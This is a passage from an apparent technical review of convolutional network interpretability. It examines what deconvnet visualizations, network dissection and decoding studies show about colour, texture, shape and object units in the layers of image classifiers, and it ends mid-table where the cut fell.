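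Their direct tests are more convincing. Across 10,000 ImageNet photographs, deconvnet pictures for two random classes differed much less than pictures made by ordinary backpropagation. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the trained VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat, and the deconvnet picture hardly changed.

### Hidden units

All these tests start from an output class, whereas Zeiler and Fergus start from a hidden convolutional unit with a limited receptive field. *Salient deconvolutional networks*, by Mahendran and Vedaldi, contains the closest test of such units. They ran a photograph of a house through the ordinary AlexNet, kept its switches, and visualized the most active unit in pool5, another unit chosen at random, and a random mixture of all the units. The three pictures barely differed, and the same was true of fc8, the output layer. The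 effect was stronger in deeper layers.

Mahendran and Vedaldi made this comparison by looking at examples, and their pictures were less sharp than those of Zeiler and Fergus, whose modified network they could not obtain. The comparison is still strong evidence against treating a late-layer picture as showing what one particular unit detects. They also found that the size of the area shown depends on the unit's receptive field rather than on what the unit has learned.

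Part of the progression that Zeiler and Fergus saw across layers could therefore come from window size. A copy of a 27-pixel window will often show a corner or an edge, and a copy of a 139-pixel window will often show a whole object. But window size cannot explain why a unit's nine strongest patches all show dogs. Mahendran and Vedaldi point out that a photograph that strongly activates a unit already represents that unit before any deconvolution. Most of the evidence for dog and keyboard units is therefore in the photographs, which the crowd workers of 2014 also had to rely on.

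This problem affects the early layers less. Springenberg and colleagues ran a deconvnet on their pooling-free network without any photograph, since the network had no switches to record. This produced clear patterns for the first three layers but no recognisable structure for the higher ones. They suggest that a low-layer unit responds to one main pattern, while a higher unit responds to many different patterns that no single image can represent.

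### The occlusion test

Zeiler and Fergus checked their deconvolution visualizations by moving a grey square across a photograph to cover one part at a time. For each position, they summed the activation in the layer 5 map that had responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph. They also recorded the probability that the network gave to the correct class.

They show the results for three photographs:

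| Photograph | What the strongest layer 5 unit responds to | What the classification depends on most |
|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian with a ball | The dog's face | The dog's face |
| Car | Text on the car | The wheel |
| Several people and a dog | The people's faces | The dog |

In each case, activity in the map dropped sharply when the square covered the area that the deconvnet picture showed. When the square covered the Pomeranian's face but left the ball visible, the network's prediction changed to "tennis ball". The other two photographs show that the most active unit is not always the one that most affects the prediction.

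The occlusion test is good evidence against the claim that the pictures have nothing to do with the unit, because it changes the image and measures the unit's own response, without relying on switches or any reverse calculation. It confirms the approximate location of the pattern but not the details of the picture, and only for the strongest unit in three photographs. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues later used occlusion on a larger scale to measure receptive fields, but they did not use it to test deconvnet pictures.

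In a related experiment, Zeiler and Fergus covered the same part of the face in photographs of five dogs and compared how the activations in layer 5 changed. A lower score means the changes were more alike from dog to dog. The scores were 0.067 and 0.069 for the two eyes and 0.079 for the nose, compared with 0.107 for random places. Layer 5 as a whole therefore seems to respond similarly to eyes in different dogs, although the experiment used only five photographs and the scores do not show which units are responsible.

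The occlusion test matters more for the grass unit than for the dog and keyboard units, because the grass unit's nine patches have no other obvious theme and the conclusion that it detects grass rests on the deconvnet pictures. The interpretation would be secure if covering the grass eliminated the unit's response and covering the foreground objects did not. Zeiler and Fergus report no such test for this unit.

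## What happens to colour and texture information in later layers

Colour and texture units make up nearly all the interpretable units in the first layer of the Places AlexNet, but less than a fifth in the last. It is tempting to conclude that the network throws this information away on the way to recognising objects. That conclusion mixes up three claims:

- Few late units are colour detectors.
- Late layers carry little information about colour.
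- Late layers make no use of colour.

The dissection counts support only the claim about detectors. They don't show what information a layer carries, which depends on all its units together, or what information the network uses, which depends on later weights.

### A colour that no single unit detects

Imagine a layer with only two units, A and B, which respond to four image patches as follows:

| Patch | Unit A | Unit B | A − B |
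|---|---|---|---|
| Red bus | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| White bus | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Red wall | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| White wall | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both units respond more to either bus than to either wall, so dissection would probably label both "bus". Unit B's response does not depend on colour. Unit A responds somewhat more to red, but no threshold on it can separate red patches from white ones, because the white bus activates it more than the red wall does. However, A minus B is 1 for every red patch and 0 for every white one, so a simple classifier with a weight of 1 for A and −1 for B can identify the colour without error, even though the layer has no red detector.

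The next layer may still ignore the colour. If all its filters give zero weight to the only unit that distinguishes a red bus from a white one, later layers can't tell the two buses apart. Trained networks can also lose detectors without losing information. When Bau and colleagues randomly mixed the units in AlexNet's conv5 layer, 80% of the unique detectors disappeared, but the layer kept all its information.

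Most of the studies below measure decodability, which is how easily a property can be read from a layer. Decodability can rise with depth even though information in the strict sense cannot. Each layer computes its values from the layer before, so it can't hold anything about the image that wasn't already in the pixels. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (Fel, Béthune and colleagues, 2024) compares this to encryption. An encrypted photograph contains as much information as the original, but a classifier without the key can do little with it.

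### Units that prefer a colour

Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues found that the share of colour-selective units in VGG-M, an ImageNet classifier with five convolutional layers, falls from 40% at conv1 to 30% at conv2 and around 20% in the deeper layers (*Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, 2017). To measure each unit's colour selectivity, they averaged up to 100 of the image crops that activated it most. The average is greyish unless the crops share a colour.

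Dissection gives a similar figure for AlexNet's first layer, where 38% of units are colour units, but only 5% for its last. The two networks had different training images, but most of the gap between their last layers probably comes from units that prefer a colour and an object at the same time. VGG-M, for example, has a conv4 unit for red mushrooms. Dissection allows only one label per unit, so it would probably label this one as an object or leave it unlabelled. Rafegas and Vanrell also found in *Color Representation in CNNs* (2017) that colour in deeper layers is strongly entangled with the shapes of objects, their parts and their surroundings.

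Averaging crops has a weakness. A ladybird unit gets a red average because ladybirds are red, even if it would respond just as strongly to a grey one. A second index, which Sanchez-Cesteros, Rincon and colleagues (2023) describe in *A Long Skip Connection for Enhanced Color Selectivity in CNN Architectures*, avoids this by showing the unit its favourite crops again in greyscale:

colour selectivity = 1 − (sum of responses to grey crops) / (sum of responses to colour crops)

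If the responses add up to 80 in colour and 60 in grey, the index is 0.25. A unit that ignores colour scores 0.

In *Color for object recognition*, Flachot and Gegenfurtner (2021) also altered the images. They took the patches that most activated each unit of AlexNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19, segmented them by colour, and changed the colours. The last convolutional layer was highly sensitive to colour, so the colour-selective units in late layers are not just a product of averaging.

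### Reading texture from a whole layer

The best evidence on texture comes from *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019), which used 1,200 artificial images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a knife with an elephant's skin. The images cover 16 classes of shape and 16 of texture, so a random guess at either is right 6.25% of the time.

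The researchers kept an ImageNet-trained network fixed and recorded one layer's activations for each image. They trained one linear classifier, which only computes weighted sums, to name the shape from these activations and another to name the texture. The test images came from examples neither classifier had seen in training, so memorising one picture of elephant skin would not have helped.

| Last convolutional layer | Shape | Texture |
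|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 77.9% | 65.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 66.2% | 80.9% |

Hermann and colleagues found that texture became easier to decode through AlexNet's convolutional layers, though shape was easier to decode than texture in each of them. In the fully connected layers, texture became easier still to decode and shape became harder. Texture units, however, are much rarer in conv5 than in conv4. The comparison is imperfect because the dissection counts come from an AlexNet trained on Places and the decoding results from one trained on ImageNet. Still, a shortage of texture detectors is weak evidence that texture information is missing.

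"Texture" also means something different in the two studies. Broden's textures are patterns such as "striped", while elephant skin belongs to a class of object the network has learned to recognise, so an elephant detector could help identify it. People whose instructions favoured texture named it correctly in only 14.2% of these images. The program that made the images uses features from an ImageNet-trained network, which may have made the textures easier for similar networks to recognise. Such programs usually copy colours along with patterns, so some of the texture score may be due to colour.

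High decodability is not evidence that a network uses the information, either. A linear classifier can decode both shape and texture from these networks' activations, but the networks usually classify such images by texture rather than shape.

### Colours need many units

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, asked how many units it takes to represent a concept. They used Broden and an ImageNet-trained AlexNet and, as in dissection, treated a unit as active at its strongest 0.5% of positions. For each concept, they learned one weight per unit. A position counted as showing the concept if the weights of the units active there had a positive sum. They compared these positions with the labels by IoU, as dissection does for single units.

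A combination of units did at least as well as the best single unit for 91.6% of concepts at conv1 and 75.7% at conv5. Most of the exceptions were concepts with few training images or very small objects. For some colours, the combination scored up to four times as high as the best single unit, so even where colour detectors exist, they hold only part of the layer's colour information.

The number of conv5 units that gave the best result varied a great deal:

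| Concept type | Conv5 units at the best score |
|---|---|
| Material, part | 8 |
| Object | 16 |
| Colour | 128 |

Colours needed 128 units, half of conv5. This suggests that the layer spreads colour over many units, but part of the reason is that colours cover a large area. Each unit is active at only 0.5% of positions, so 16 units can cover at most 8% of them. An average colour covers 9.1% of the pixels and would need at least 18 or 19 units, while an object that covers 1% could need only two. Area therefore doesn't explain most of the 128 units.

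Fong and Vedaldi also trained classifiers to tell whether an image contains a concept. Results for both tasks generally improved with depth, with colours the notable exception. Textures have no pixel labels, so they appear only in the classification task. The paper does not list them as an exception, which agrees with the decoding results of Hermann and colleagues.

The weights also give a small hint of how conv5 stores colour. When the researchers subtracted the weights for "green" from those for "grass" and added those for "blue", the nearest concept was "sky". The similarity was only 0.17, where 1 means identical, so this is suggestive at best.

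### Colour becomes tied to form

In *Joint representation of color and form in convolutional neural networks*, Taylor and Xu (2021) measured colour information in whole layers without concept labels. They showed five ImageNet-trained networks 50 objects in 12 colours of equal brightness and saturation, and compared each layer's response patterns for the same object in different colours. If a layer had discarded colour, its patterns would be the same.

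The networks' responses to different colours differed in every layer that Taylor and Xu sampled, including the fully connected ones. Because these networks have no noise, even a minute difference counts, so the trends across layers are more informative. The differences grew through AlexNet until the final layer, shrank overall in VGG19 and followed no clear pattern in GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and CORNet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system. In AlexNet and ResNet-50, the differences were larger after training than with random weights, so learning to recognise objects had strengthened colour coding. *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition* reports that an ImageNet-trained network can represent colour categories, although its training labels name objects.

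The relation between colour and form changed across the layers of all five networks. Twelve colours make 66 pairs, so each object has a list of 66 colour similarities in each layer. In the first layer, these lists were almost the same for all objects, with an average correlation above 0.98. For example, red differed from orange and from blue in much the same way on a hat as on a necklace. The correlation fell in later layers, so the similarities between colours increasingly depended on the object.

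The same thing happened with plain silhouettes and even with tilted bars. It also happened in a ResNet-50 trained on images restyled with the colours and textures of random paintings, so it does not depend on objects having typical colours, such as yellow for bananas.

This could explain why colours were the exception in Net2Vec. A classifier has to use one set of weights to detect "red" on every object, which is harder if the layer represents red differently on each. A classifier that is also given the object's identity may still be able to detect the colour.

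### How early features reach the last layers

In a plain stack of layers such as AlexNet, colour information can reach the last layer only if the filters in each earlier layer pass it on. *An analysis of information segregation in parallel streams* suggests that they do, based on networks whose layers form two separate streams. The more the streams differed in colour selectivity at the first layer, the more they differed at each of the next four, with correlations between 0.61 and 0.80. The correlations were only 0.21 to 0.41 for differences in how fine a pattern the streams preferred.

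ResNets give early features an easier route. Their layers form blocks, and a residual connection adds each block's input to what the block computes:

output = input + change

If a block receives the values 5 and 2 and computes changes of 0 and 3, it outputs 5 and 5. The first value passes through without a filter having to copy it. A later block can still remove that value by adding −5, so the connection makes it easy for a feature to persist but does not guarantee it.

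Fel and colleagues examined this in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They extracted 10,000 features from the penultimate layer, about five times as many as it has units. Each feature is a pattern of activity across the units, like A minus B in the earlier example. They scored its complexity as

K = 1 − (average decodability of the feature across the layers)

A feature with a decodability of 0.9 in each of four layers has a complexity of 0.1. A feature with decodabilities of 0, 0, 0.2 and 1 has a complexity of 0.7, because it becomes decodable only near the end.

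The simplest features included colour-based features for sky and sea, lines, blurred backgrounds and watermarks. The most complex included whiskers, insect legs and ears. The sky and sea features were found in the penultimate layer, which is good evidence that colour information survives almost to the output.

The researchers took the 100 simplest and the 100 most complex features and measured how closely each block's input, and the change the block made to it, resembled each feature's final values. For simple features, the input carried nearly all the information from about the third block onwards. Complex features built up gradually in both the input and the change. Some of this follows from the definition, since a feature counts as simple only if it can already be read from early layers. The new finding is that later blocks leave simple features largely unchanged.

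Colour information can persist without residual connections, since AlexNet has none and its colour differences grow with depth, but a more direct route does seem to help. Sanchez-Cesteros and colleagues added a connection from the first block to the last in VGG16, DenseNet121 and ResNet50, which made the networks more colour-selective and generally more accurate. In VGG16, they shrank the first block's maps by max-pooling and fed them into the last block together with its usual input. The connection also carries edges and textures, so colour may not be the only reason for the better accuracy.

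### Colour units in CLIP

Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025), in *Color in Visual-Language Models*, looked for colour units in a version of CLIP with a ResNet-like image network. Using the greyscale index, they found somewhat fewer colour-selective units than object classifiers usually have. They suggest that learning to read text may have turned some colour units into pattern units.

Arias and colleagues sorted the units by their responses to 495,000 images of colour words, such as "green" in pink letters on a blue background. In the shallow layers, many units preferred black, white or grey, and another large group preferred a colour such as red or blue. Units that preferred a particular colour word became more common in deeper layers. This shift from colours to words resembles the layer order, although some of the black, white and grey units may be edge detectors. Arias and colleagues connect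 these units with basic shapes and the fine detail of letters.

The shallow layers also contained multimodal colour units, which prefer the same colour whether it appears in the lettering, in the background or as a written word, although earlier studies had found multimodal units only in deep layers. A shallow unit usually has a small receptive field, so it may respond to strokes that are common in one word rather than to the word itself.

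Colour information also reaches CLIP's output. The researchers compared images of a coloured shape on a background of another colour with sentences that named different colours. The best-matching sentence named the correct colour for 83% of the shapes and 81% of the backgrounds. But when the image showed a colour word on a white background, the best match named the colour of the letters in only 16.7% of images and the written word in 81.1%. Since CLIP identifies the colours of shapes well, it probably had not lost the colour of the letters, but the written word had more influence on the match.

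### Whether the network uses colour

The simplest way to test whether a network uses colour is to remove it from the input. When Rafegas and colleagues converted ImageNet photographs to greyscale, the share that VGG-M misclassified rose from 27.5% to 51.1%. Flachot and Gegenfurtner found that changing the colours of images also led to misclassifications.

These tests show that the networks rely on colour, but not that their late layers do. Converting an image to greyscale can hide the border between a red berry and an equally bright green leaf, so some of the errors may come from early layers that no longer detect the berry's outline. A network trained on colour photographs may also do badly on grey ones just because they are unfamiliar.

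Fel and colleagues provide more direct evidence about the end of the network. A ResNet computes its class scores as weighted sums of the penultimate layer's activations, so they could calculate exactly how much each feature adds to a score. After the first pass through the training images, simple and complex features mattered about equally, but by the end of training the simple ones tended to matter more. The simple features include lines, watermarks and the colour-based features for sky and sea.

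Of the three claims, the evidence supports only the one about detectors, and even so, about a fifth of VGG-M's late units prefer a colour. Late layers carry colour information, but its form depends on the object and it is often spread over many units. The claim that late layers do not use colour is very probably wrong for ImageNet classifiers. Most of this evidence comes from those classifiers, and the Places AlexNet used for the dissection counts may rely on colour more or less than they do.

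## What late-layer object detectors respond to

If dissection labels a late unit "bus", the unit's strongest responses overlap buses better than they overlap any other concept in Broden. The table lists four further claims that readers might easily infer from the label, each with an example of a unit for which the claim is false.

| Claim about a "bus" unit | A unit for which it is false |
|---|---|
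| Its active regions overlap buses | A unit that responds to sky |
| It separates images with a bus from images without one | A unit that responds to all large vehicles |
| It responds to the shape of a bus | A unit that responds to glossy yellow panels |
| It needs the parts of a bus in the right arrangement | A unit that responds to any row of windows |

Dissection tests only the overlap, so with a threshold of 0.04, the units in the last three rows could all count as bus detectors. Other experiments provide evidence about the remaining claims, but many of them measure a whole layer or the network's final output. Only tests of single units provide direct evidence about a unit's label.

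### Hits, misses and false alarms

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, recorded how single units in an ImageNet-trained AlexNet responded to the 721,536 photographs that the network classified correctly. One unit is in fc6, the first fully connected layer. Of the 60 photographs that activate it most, 59 show monarch butterflies, far more than the 75% that the 2014 crowd study required of an object detector. But the other 1,182 of the collection's 1,241 monarch photographs activate the unit less strongly, and 72 of them do not activate it at all.

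A lower threshold catches more monarchs but also lets in more photographs of other things. Gale and colleagues looked for the threshold with the highest informedness, which is

informedness = hit rate + correct rejection rate − 1

The hit rate is the share of monarch photographs above the threshold, and the correct rejection rate is the share of all other photographs below it. A perfect detector scores 1, and a unit that responds equally often to every class scores 0. The monarch unit scored 0.82. Even so, Gale and colleagues report that over 99% of the photographs above the threshold showed something other than a monarch, although their other figures imply slightly less than 99%. This share was at least 96% for every unit in the sample. They concluded that networks of this kind do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers.

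Dissection could not have labelled the monarch unit, because fully connected layers have no activation maps. But the study also covers 49 convolutional units that dissection had labelled "bus" in two deeper networks. The test set had 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of them from the three bus classes. Five of the units show how much the results vary:

| Network | Training images | IoU for "bus" | Buses among the 100 strongest photographs |
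|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Places365 | 0.15 | 53 |
| VGG-16 | Places365 | 0.04 | 12 |
| GoogLeNet | Places365 | 0.17 | 27 |
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet | 0.11 | 0 |
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet | 0.08 | 58 |

Fewer than a third of random sets of 100 photographs would contain a bus, so most of these units clearly favour buses. All 49 also responded more strongly on average to buses than to other photographs. But even the best unit had 42 other photographs in its top 100, and the unit with the highest IoU in the ImageNet-trained GoogLeNet had no buses in its top 100. ImageNet gives each photograph a single class, so a photograph labelled as a traffic light counts as an error even if there is a bus in the background. This probably explains some of the errors, but is unlikely to explain all 100 for the GoogLeNet unit.

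### The airplane unit

Bau and colleagues describe a much more successful unit, unit 150 in the last convolutional layer of their Places-trained VGG-16. It has an IoU of 9.0% with airplanes, although the network was never given airplane labels. The network's training classes included airfields, hangars and runways, which do not always contain airplanes.

The researchers then used the unit to classify ImageNet photographs, counting a photograph as an airplane if the unit's peak activation exceeded 23.4. This separated ImageNet's two airplane classes, "airliner" and "warplane", from the other classes with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%.

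The airplane unit, which was presented as evidence for object detectors, is a slightly worse classifier than the monarch unit, which was presented as evidence against them. The two units were scored with different measures, but balanced accuracy is the average of the hit rate and the correct rejection rate, so it converts directly into informedness. The airplane unit's balanced accuracy of 85.6% gives an informedness of 2 × 0.856 − 1 = 0.71. The monarch unit's informedness is 0.82, which is equivalent to a balanced accuracy of 91%.

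The two papers reach different conclusions mainly because objects of any one class are rare in ImageNet. Suppose the airplane unit catches 85.6% of the airplanes and rejects 85.6% of everything else:

| Test set | Airplanes above the threshold | Other images above the threshold | Share that are airplanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 airplanes, 1,000 others | 856 | 144 | 86% |
| 200 airplanes, 99,800 others | 171 | 14,371 | 1.2% |

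The second test set has the proportions of ImageNet, where two of the 1,000 classes are airplanes. The unit and its threshold are the same in both rows, but almost 99% of its alarms are false in the second. Gale and colleagues suggest that a unit might reasonably count as a detector if some threshold gives more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. The airplane unit meets that standard on the first test set, but does not meet it on the second at this threshold.

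Balanced accuracy is the better measure for comparing units because it does not depend on how common the object is. The share of responses that are false alarms is more useful for inferring what is in a picture from a unit's response. In ordinary photographs, a strong response from the airplane unit makes an airplane much more likely, but the photograph probably still doesn't contain one.

A unit with an IoU of 9.0% can also separate images well, because IoU measures pixel overlap, while the classification test needs only one strong response per image. Suppose every airplane covers 10,000 pixels, and a unit responds to 900 pixels of the tail and to nothing else. Its IoU would be 9.0%, but it would perfectly separate images with airplanes from images without them.

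A unit can miss its object when other objects in the picture weaken its response. *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations* (Jacob, Pramod and colleagues, 2021) measured this effect for single units in a late layer of VGG-16. The response to two objects together was about 0.60 times the sum of the responses to each object alone. At that ratio, a unit that responds with 10 to a dog and 0 to a vase would respond with about 6 to both, which may be below its threshold.

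### Shape or texture

A unit could distinguish buses from other things by their paint, windows or outline. In the best-known experiment on this question, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whole networks. They made 1,280 images that, like the images in the decoding experiments, combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They defined shape as the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, and texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout. A texture can therefore contain small shapes, as in a picture full of bottles, which counts as a bottle texture.

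The images covered 16 classes. An answer counted if it named either the shape or the texture, and the shape bias is the percentage of these answers that named the shape.

| | Shape bias in 2018 |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

The network's design does not force this result. Geirhos and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs in which the styles of random paintings had replaced the original textures, and its shape bias was 81%.

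The test measures the network's final classification, so it cannot show what a single unit responds to. A network could have units that detect the shape of a cat and still classify the image as an elephant because its units for elephant skin have more influence on the output. Classifiers trained on the outputs of late layers can identify both shape and texture. More recent studies dispute even the conclusion about final classifications.

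One problem is the background. The program that makes the images spreads the texture over the whole picture, while the shape occupies only part of it. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, changed the images and tested an ordinary ResNet-50 again:

| Change to the images | Shape bias of ResNet-50 |
|---|---|
| None | 21.4% |
| Background removed | 66.3% |
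| Background removed, object at half size | 87.7% |

Shrinking the object helps because it reduces the textured area more than the length of the outline. An object shrunk to half its width and height keeps a quarter of its textured area but half the length of its outline. The same network can therefore appear strongly biased towards texture or towards shape, depending on how much of each the picture contains.

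*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) raises two further objections. The transferred textures also carry colours and pieces of outline, and the people in the 2018 study chose their answers from icons that showed silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape.

Their own test removes one kind of information at a time instead of making two kinds conflict. A filter smooths away texture, converting the image to greyscale removes colour, and cutting it into a grid and shuffling the pieces disrupts shape. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

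| | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training | CLIP transformer | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture smoothed | 79.5% | 86.7% | 94.9% | 97.9% |
| Colour removed | 92.4% | 94.8% | 98.4% | 99.9% |
| 3 × 3 pieces shuffled | 83.2% | 94.3% | 95.9% | 96.5% |
| 6 × 6 pieces shuffled | 27.6% | 61.8% | 75.8% | 76.3% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mostly on local shape, the form of an object's parts, and that modern training makes them less dependent on it. However, the comparison is somewhat biased towards shape, because by the paper's own measures smoothing left about 52% of the texture in an image, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. A ResNet-50 had also classified most of the photographs with high confidence. The test is therefore good evidence that a network can recognise clear photographs without much fine texture, but weaker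 evidence that shape matters more than texture.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that many of the 2018 images are hard to recognise at all. When ImageNet-trained networks could choose from all 1,000 classes, their first choice was the correct shape for 4% of the images on average and the correct texture for 21%. Shape bias depends only on the ratio of these two numbers, so a network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same shape bias as one that gets 80% and 20% right.

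Kim and colleagues made separate images of shapes and textures, using ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries. Each image's score is 1 divided by the rank the network gives the correct class, so an image scores 1/2 if the correct class is the network's second choice. The texture preference is the average texture score divided by the sum of the average texture and shape scores. For ResNet-50 it was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the 2018 images.

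The value of 0.49 also depends on the choice of classes, since harder shapes or easier textures would raise it. The newer studies make the general claim of a strong texture bias hard to defend, but they do not establish that networks prefer shape in general.

### Shape and texture in single units

These experiments on final answers do not show what an individual bus or dog unit responds to. In the more direct silhouette experiments with AlexNet, some late units responded to shape, but perhaps only to a short section of an object's border.

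Jacob and colleagues measured how selective VGG-16's units are for shapes and for textures. In the fifth convolutional block and the fully connected layers, units that responded to only a few shapes also tended to respond to only a few textures. This doesn't support a neat division of late units into shape units and texture units. The tendency was even stronger in an untrained network, so it probably comes from the architecture rather than from learning about objects.

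Another way to study a single unit is to generate images that activate it as strongly as possible. Gale and colleagues did this for all 256 conv5 units of the ImageNet AlexNet and showed people 100 images per unit. The viewers had to say whether the images had an object, animal or place in common, and to answer no if they shared only a colour, shape or texture. At least 80% of the viewers answered yes for only 11 of the conv5 units (4.3%), compared with 59.3% of the units in the output layer.

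By comparison, dissection finds 49 object detectors in the last convolutional layer of an ImageNet AlexNet. Many of these may respond most strongly to something common on an object that does not look like the object by itself, such as a patch of fur. The generator may also have failed to produce recognisable objects for some units that do detect them, so the true count could be higher than 11.

*Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity* (2023) reports that a network's strongest responses mainly carry the structure of parts, while the weaker ones mainly carry texture. Images generated without the strongest responses lost much of their structure. This test involved many units together. If the result also holds for individual object detectors, dissection makes them look more responsive to shape than they are, because it uses only the strongest 0.5%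 of responses.

### Natural parts

People see objects as made of natural parts, such as the head and handle of a hammer. If a drawing shows an object broken at such a joint, people find it more similar to the whole object than if the break is somewhere else. Jacob and colleagues tested whether the layers of VGG-16 behave the same way. For each layer, they measured the distance between the activations for the whole object and for each broken version:

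part-processing index = (dᵤ − dₙ) / (dᵤ + dₙ)

Here dₙ is the distance for a break at a natural joint and dᵤ is the distance for an unnatural break. If dₙ is 4 and dᵤ is 6, the index is 0.2. A positive index means the layer resembles human perception in this respect.

In VGG-16, the index was positive in the intermediate layers and became negative in the fourth or fifth convolutional block. It did not fall this way in an untrained network, so training seems to cause the drop. The late layers, where most object detectors are, therefore do not treat natural parts as people do. But the index describes whole layers, and a few units could behave differently. It also does not test whether parts need to be in the right place, because neither kind of break rearranges them.

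The Thatcher effect comes closer to a test of arrangement. A face whose eyes and mouth have been turned upside down looks grotesque when the photograph is upright but almost normal when the whole photograph is upside down. A layer shows the effect if its activations for the normal and the altered face differ more when the faces are upright than when they are upside down. In VGG-16, the effect appeared in the fourth and fifth convolutional blocks and the first fully connected layers, then turned slightly negative in the last two layers. It was absent in an untrained network and became steadily stronger with depth in a version trained to recognise faces.

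VGG-16's late convolutional layers, which contain the units labeled by network dissection, show a Thatcher effect. Jacob and colleagues list the network as having none because they count an effect only if the last layer shows it. The effect in the late convolutional layers complicates the usual view that VGG-16 is insensitive to how parts fit together.

### The same pieces in a different order

Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested arrangement more directly in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. They used an image generator to make 72 pairs of pictures. The two pictures in a pair contain the same 16 square pieces in different orders; one might show a wolf and the other an elephant. A network scores a point only if it correctly names both animals from a choice of nine. A network that ignored arrangement completely would give both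 pictures the same answer and score nothing.

| Network | Pairs with both animals correct |
|---|---|
| BagNets | 1.4% to 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 16.7% |
| Supervised transformer (ViT-B/16) | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | 61.1% |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | 77.8% |

The units in BagNets have receptive fields of at most 9, 17 or 33 pixels, so these networks cannot compare distant parts of a picture. Their low scores suggest that details along the borders between pieces do not reveal the answer. BagNets still classify 41% to 61% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. A network can evidently recognise many objects without checking how their parts fit together, and a unit could presumably do the same.

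ResNet-50 named both animals in 12 of the 72 pairs, so it is at least somewhat sensitive to arrangement. The pictures also look like paintings, which may make them harder for a network trained on photographs.

Doshi and colleagues then compared the layers and found that in every layer of ResNet-50, two pictures made of the same pieces had more similar activations than two pictures of the same animal made of different pieces. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, similarity depended mostly on the pieces, but by the end it depended only on the animal. These results describe whole layers, whereas the scores in the table are for final answers.

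A viewer or network that recognises a shuffled object doesn't need the correct arrangement to answer, but may still be sensitive to it. In the shuffling experiment by Burgert and colleagues, ResNet-50 kept 83.2% of its accuracy after the 3 × 3 shuffle, and people kept 96.5% even though they can see that a picture is out of order. In *Semantic Apertures* (2026), the target class scored higher with the correct arrangement than with the scrambled one in all 21 comparisons. Scrambling also changes local details of an image, so the paper does not attribute the difference to the overall arrangement alone.

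These tests also may not detect a single unit's sensitivity to how parts are arranged. Each piece is about 75 pixels wide in a 3 × 3 shuffle of an image 224 pixels wide, and 64 pixels wide in the animal pictures. A typical unit in AlexNet's last convolutional layer uses a region about 72 pixels wide, which is about the size of one piece. Because the unit applies the same filter everywhere, moving a piece mostly just moves the unit's response. The unit could depend strongly on the arrangement of eyes and nose within a dog's face and still be largely unaffected by either shuffle.

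The 6 × 6 shuffle, with pieces about 37 pixels wide, would disrupt what such a unit responds to. It reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to 27.6% of its original level, so arrangement at this smaller scale may matter a great deal, although the cuts also damage the parts themselves. The shuffling experiments measured the network's final answer, not the responses of individual units. To test a dog unit's label directly, one could shuffle small pieces within the regions that activate it most and measure how far its response falls.

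## Whether the order shows that objects are composed from simpler features

Many people read the layer order as evidence that a network builds objects out of simpler features. The reasoning usually has four steps:

1. Late units match objects.
2. Earlier units match simpler concepts, such as colours, textures and parts.
3. Each layer computes its values from the layer before it.
4. Object units therefore combine the responses of colour, texture and part units.

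The fourth step is feature composition. Zhou and colleagues come close to claiming this when they explain the layer order by the "compositional structure of the CNN layers", but they infer only that deeper layers should have a higher capacity to represent visually complex concepts.

"Compositional" can also be meant in the mathematical sense, where composing two functions means applying one to the output of the other. *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues, 2017) uses the word this way when it calls AlexNet and VGG compositional. An AlexNet with random weights is as compositional in this sense as a trained one, so the term doesn't imply that the trained weights combine simpler features into objects.

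### What the wiring leaves open

In AlexNet, a conv5 unit receives input only from conv4, so whatever it detects must be a function of conv4 responses. But the wiring does not determine which conv4 units matter. In the dissection counts for the Places copy, only 17 of the 384 conv4 units are part units, while 127 are object units and 126 have no description that raters accepted. A conv5 bus unit could depend mostly on units without an accepted description, or it could largely repeat the response of a conv4 unit that already detects buses.

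A label also describes only part of a unit's output, because dissection bases it on the unit's strongest 0.5% of responses, while the next layer receives all of them. Suppose a unit responds with 10 to a wheel and with 2 to any dark surface, and dissection labels it "wheel". If a later unit's 3 × 3 window covers one wheel position and eight dark ones, and weights them equally, it receives more from the dark surfaces (16) than from the wheel (10).

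Two invented networks show how the same layer order can arise with or without assembling parts. Both have an early layer of colour and texture units, a middle layer with one unit each for wheels, windows, yellow and grids, and a single late unit. In network P, the late unit adds the wheel and window responses, subtracts 1 and replaces a negative result with zero. In network Q, it does the same with the yellow and grid responses.

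| Image | Wheel | Window | Yellow | Grid | Late unit in P | Late unit in Q |
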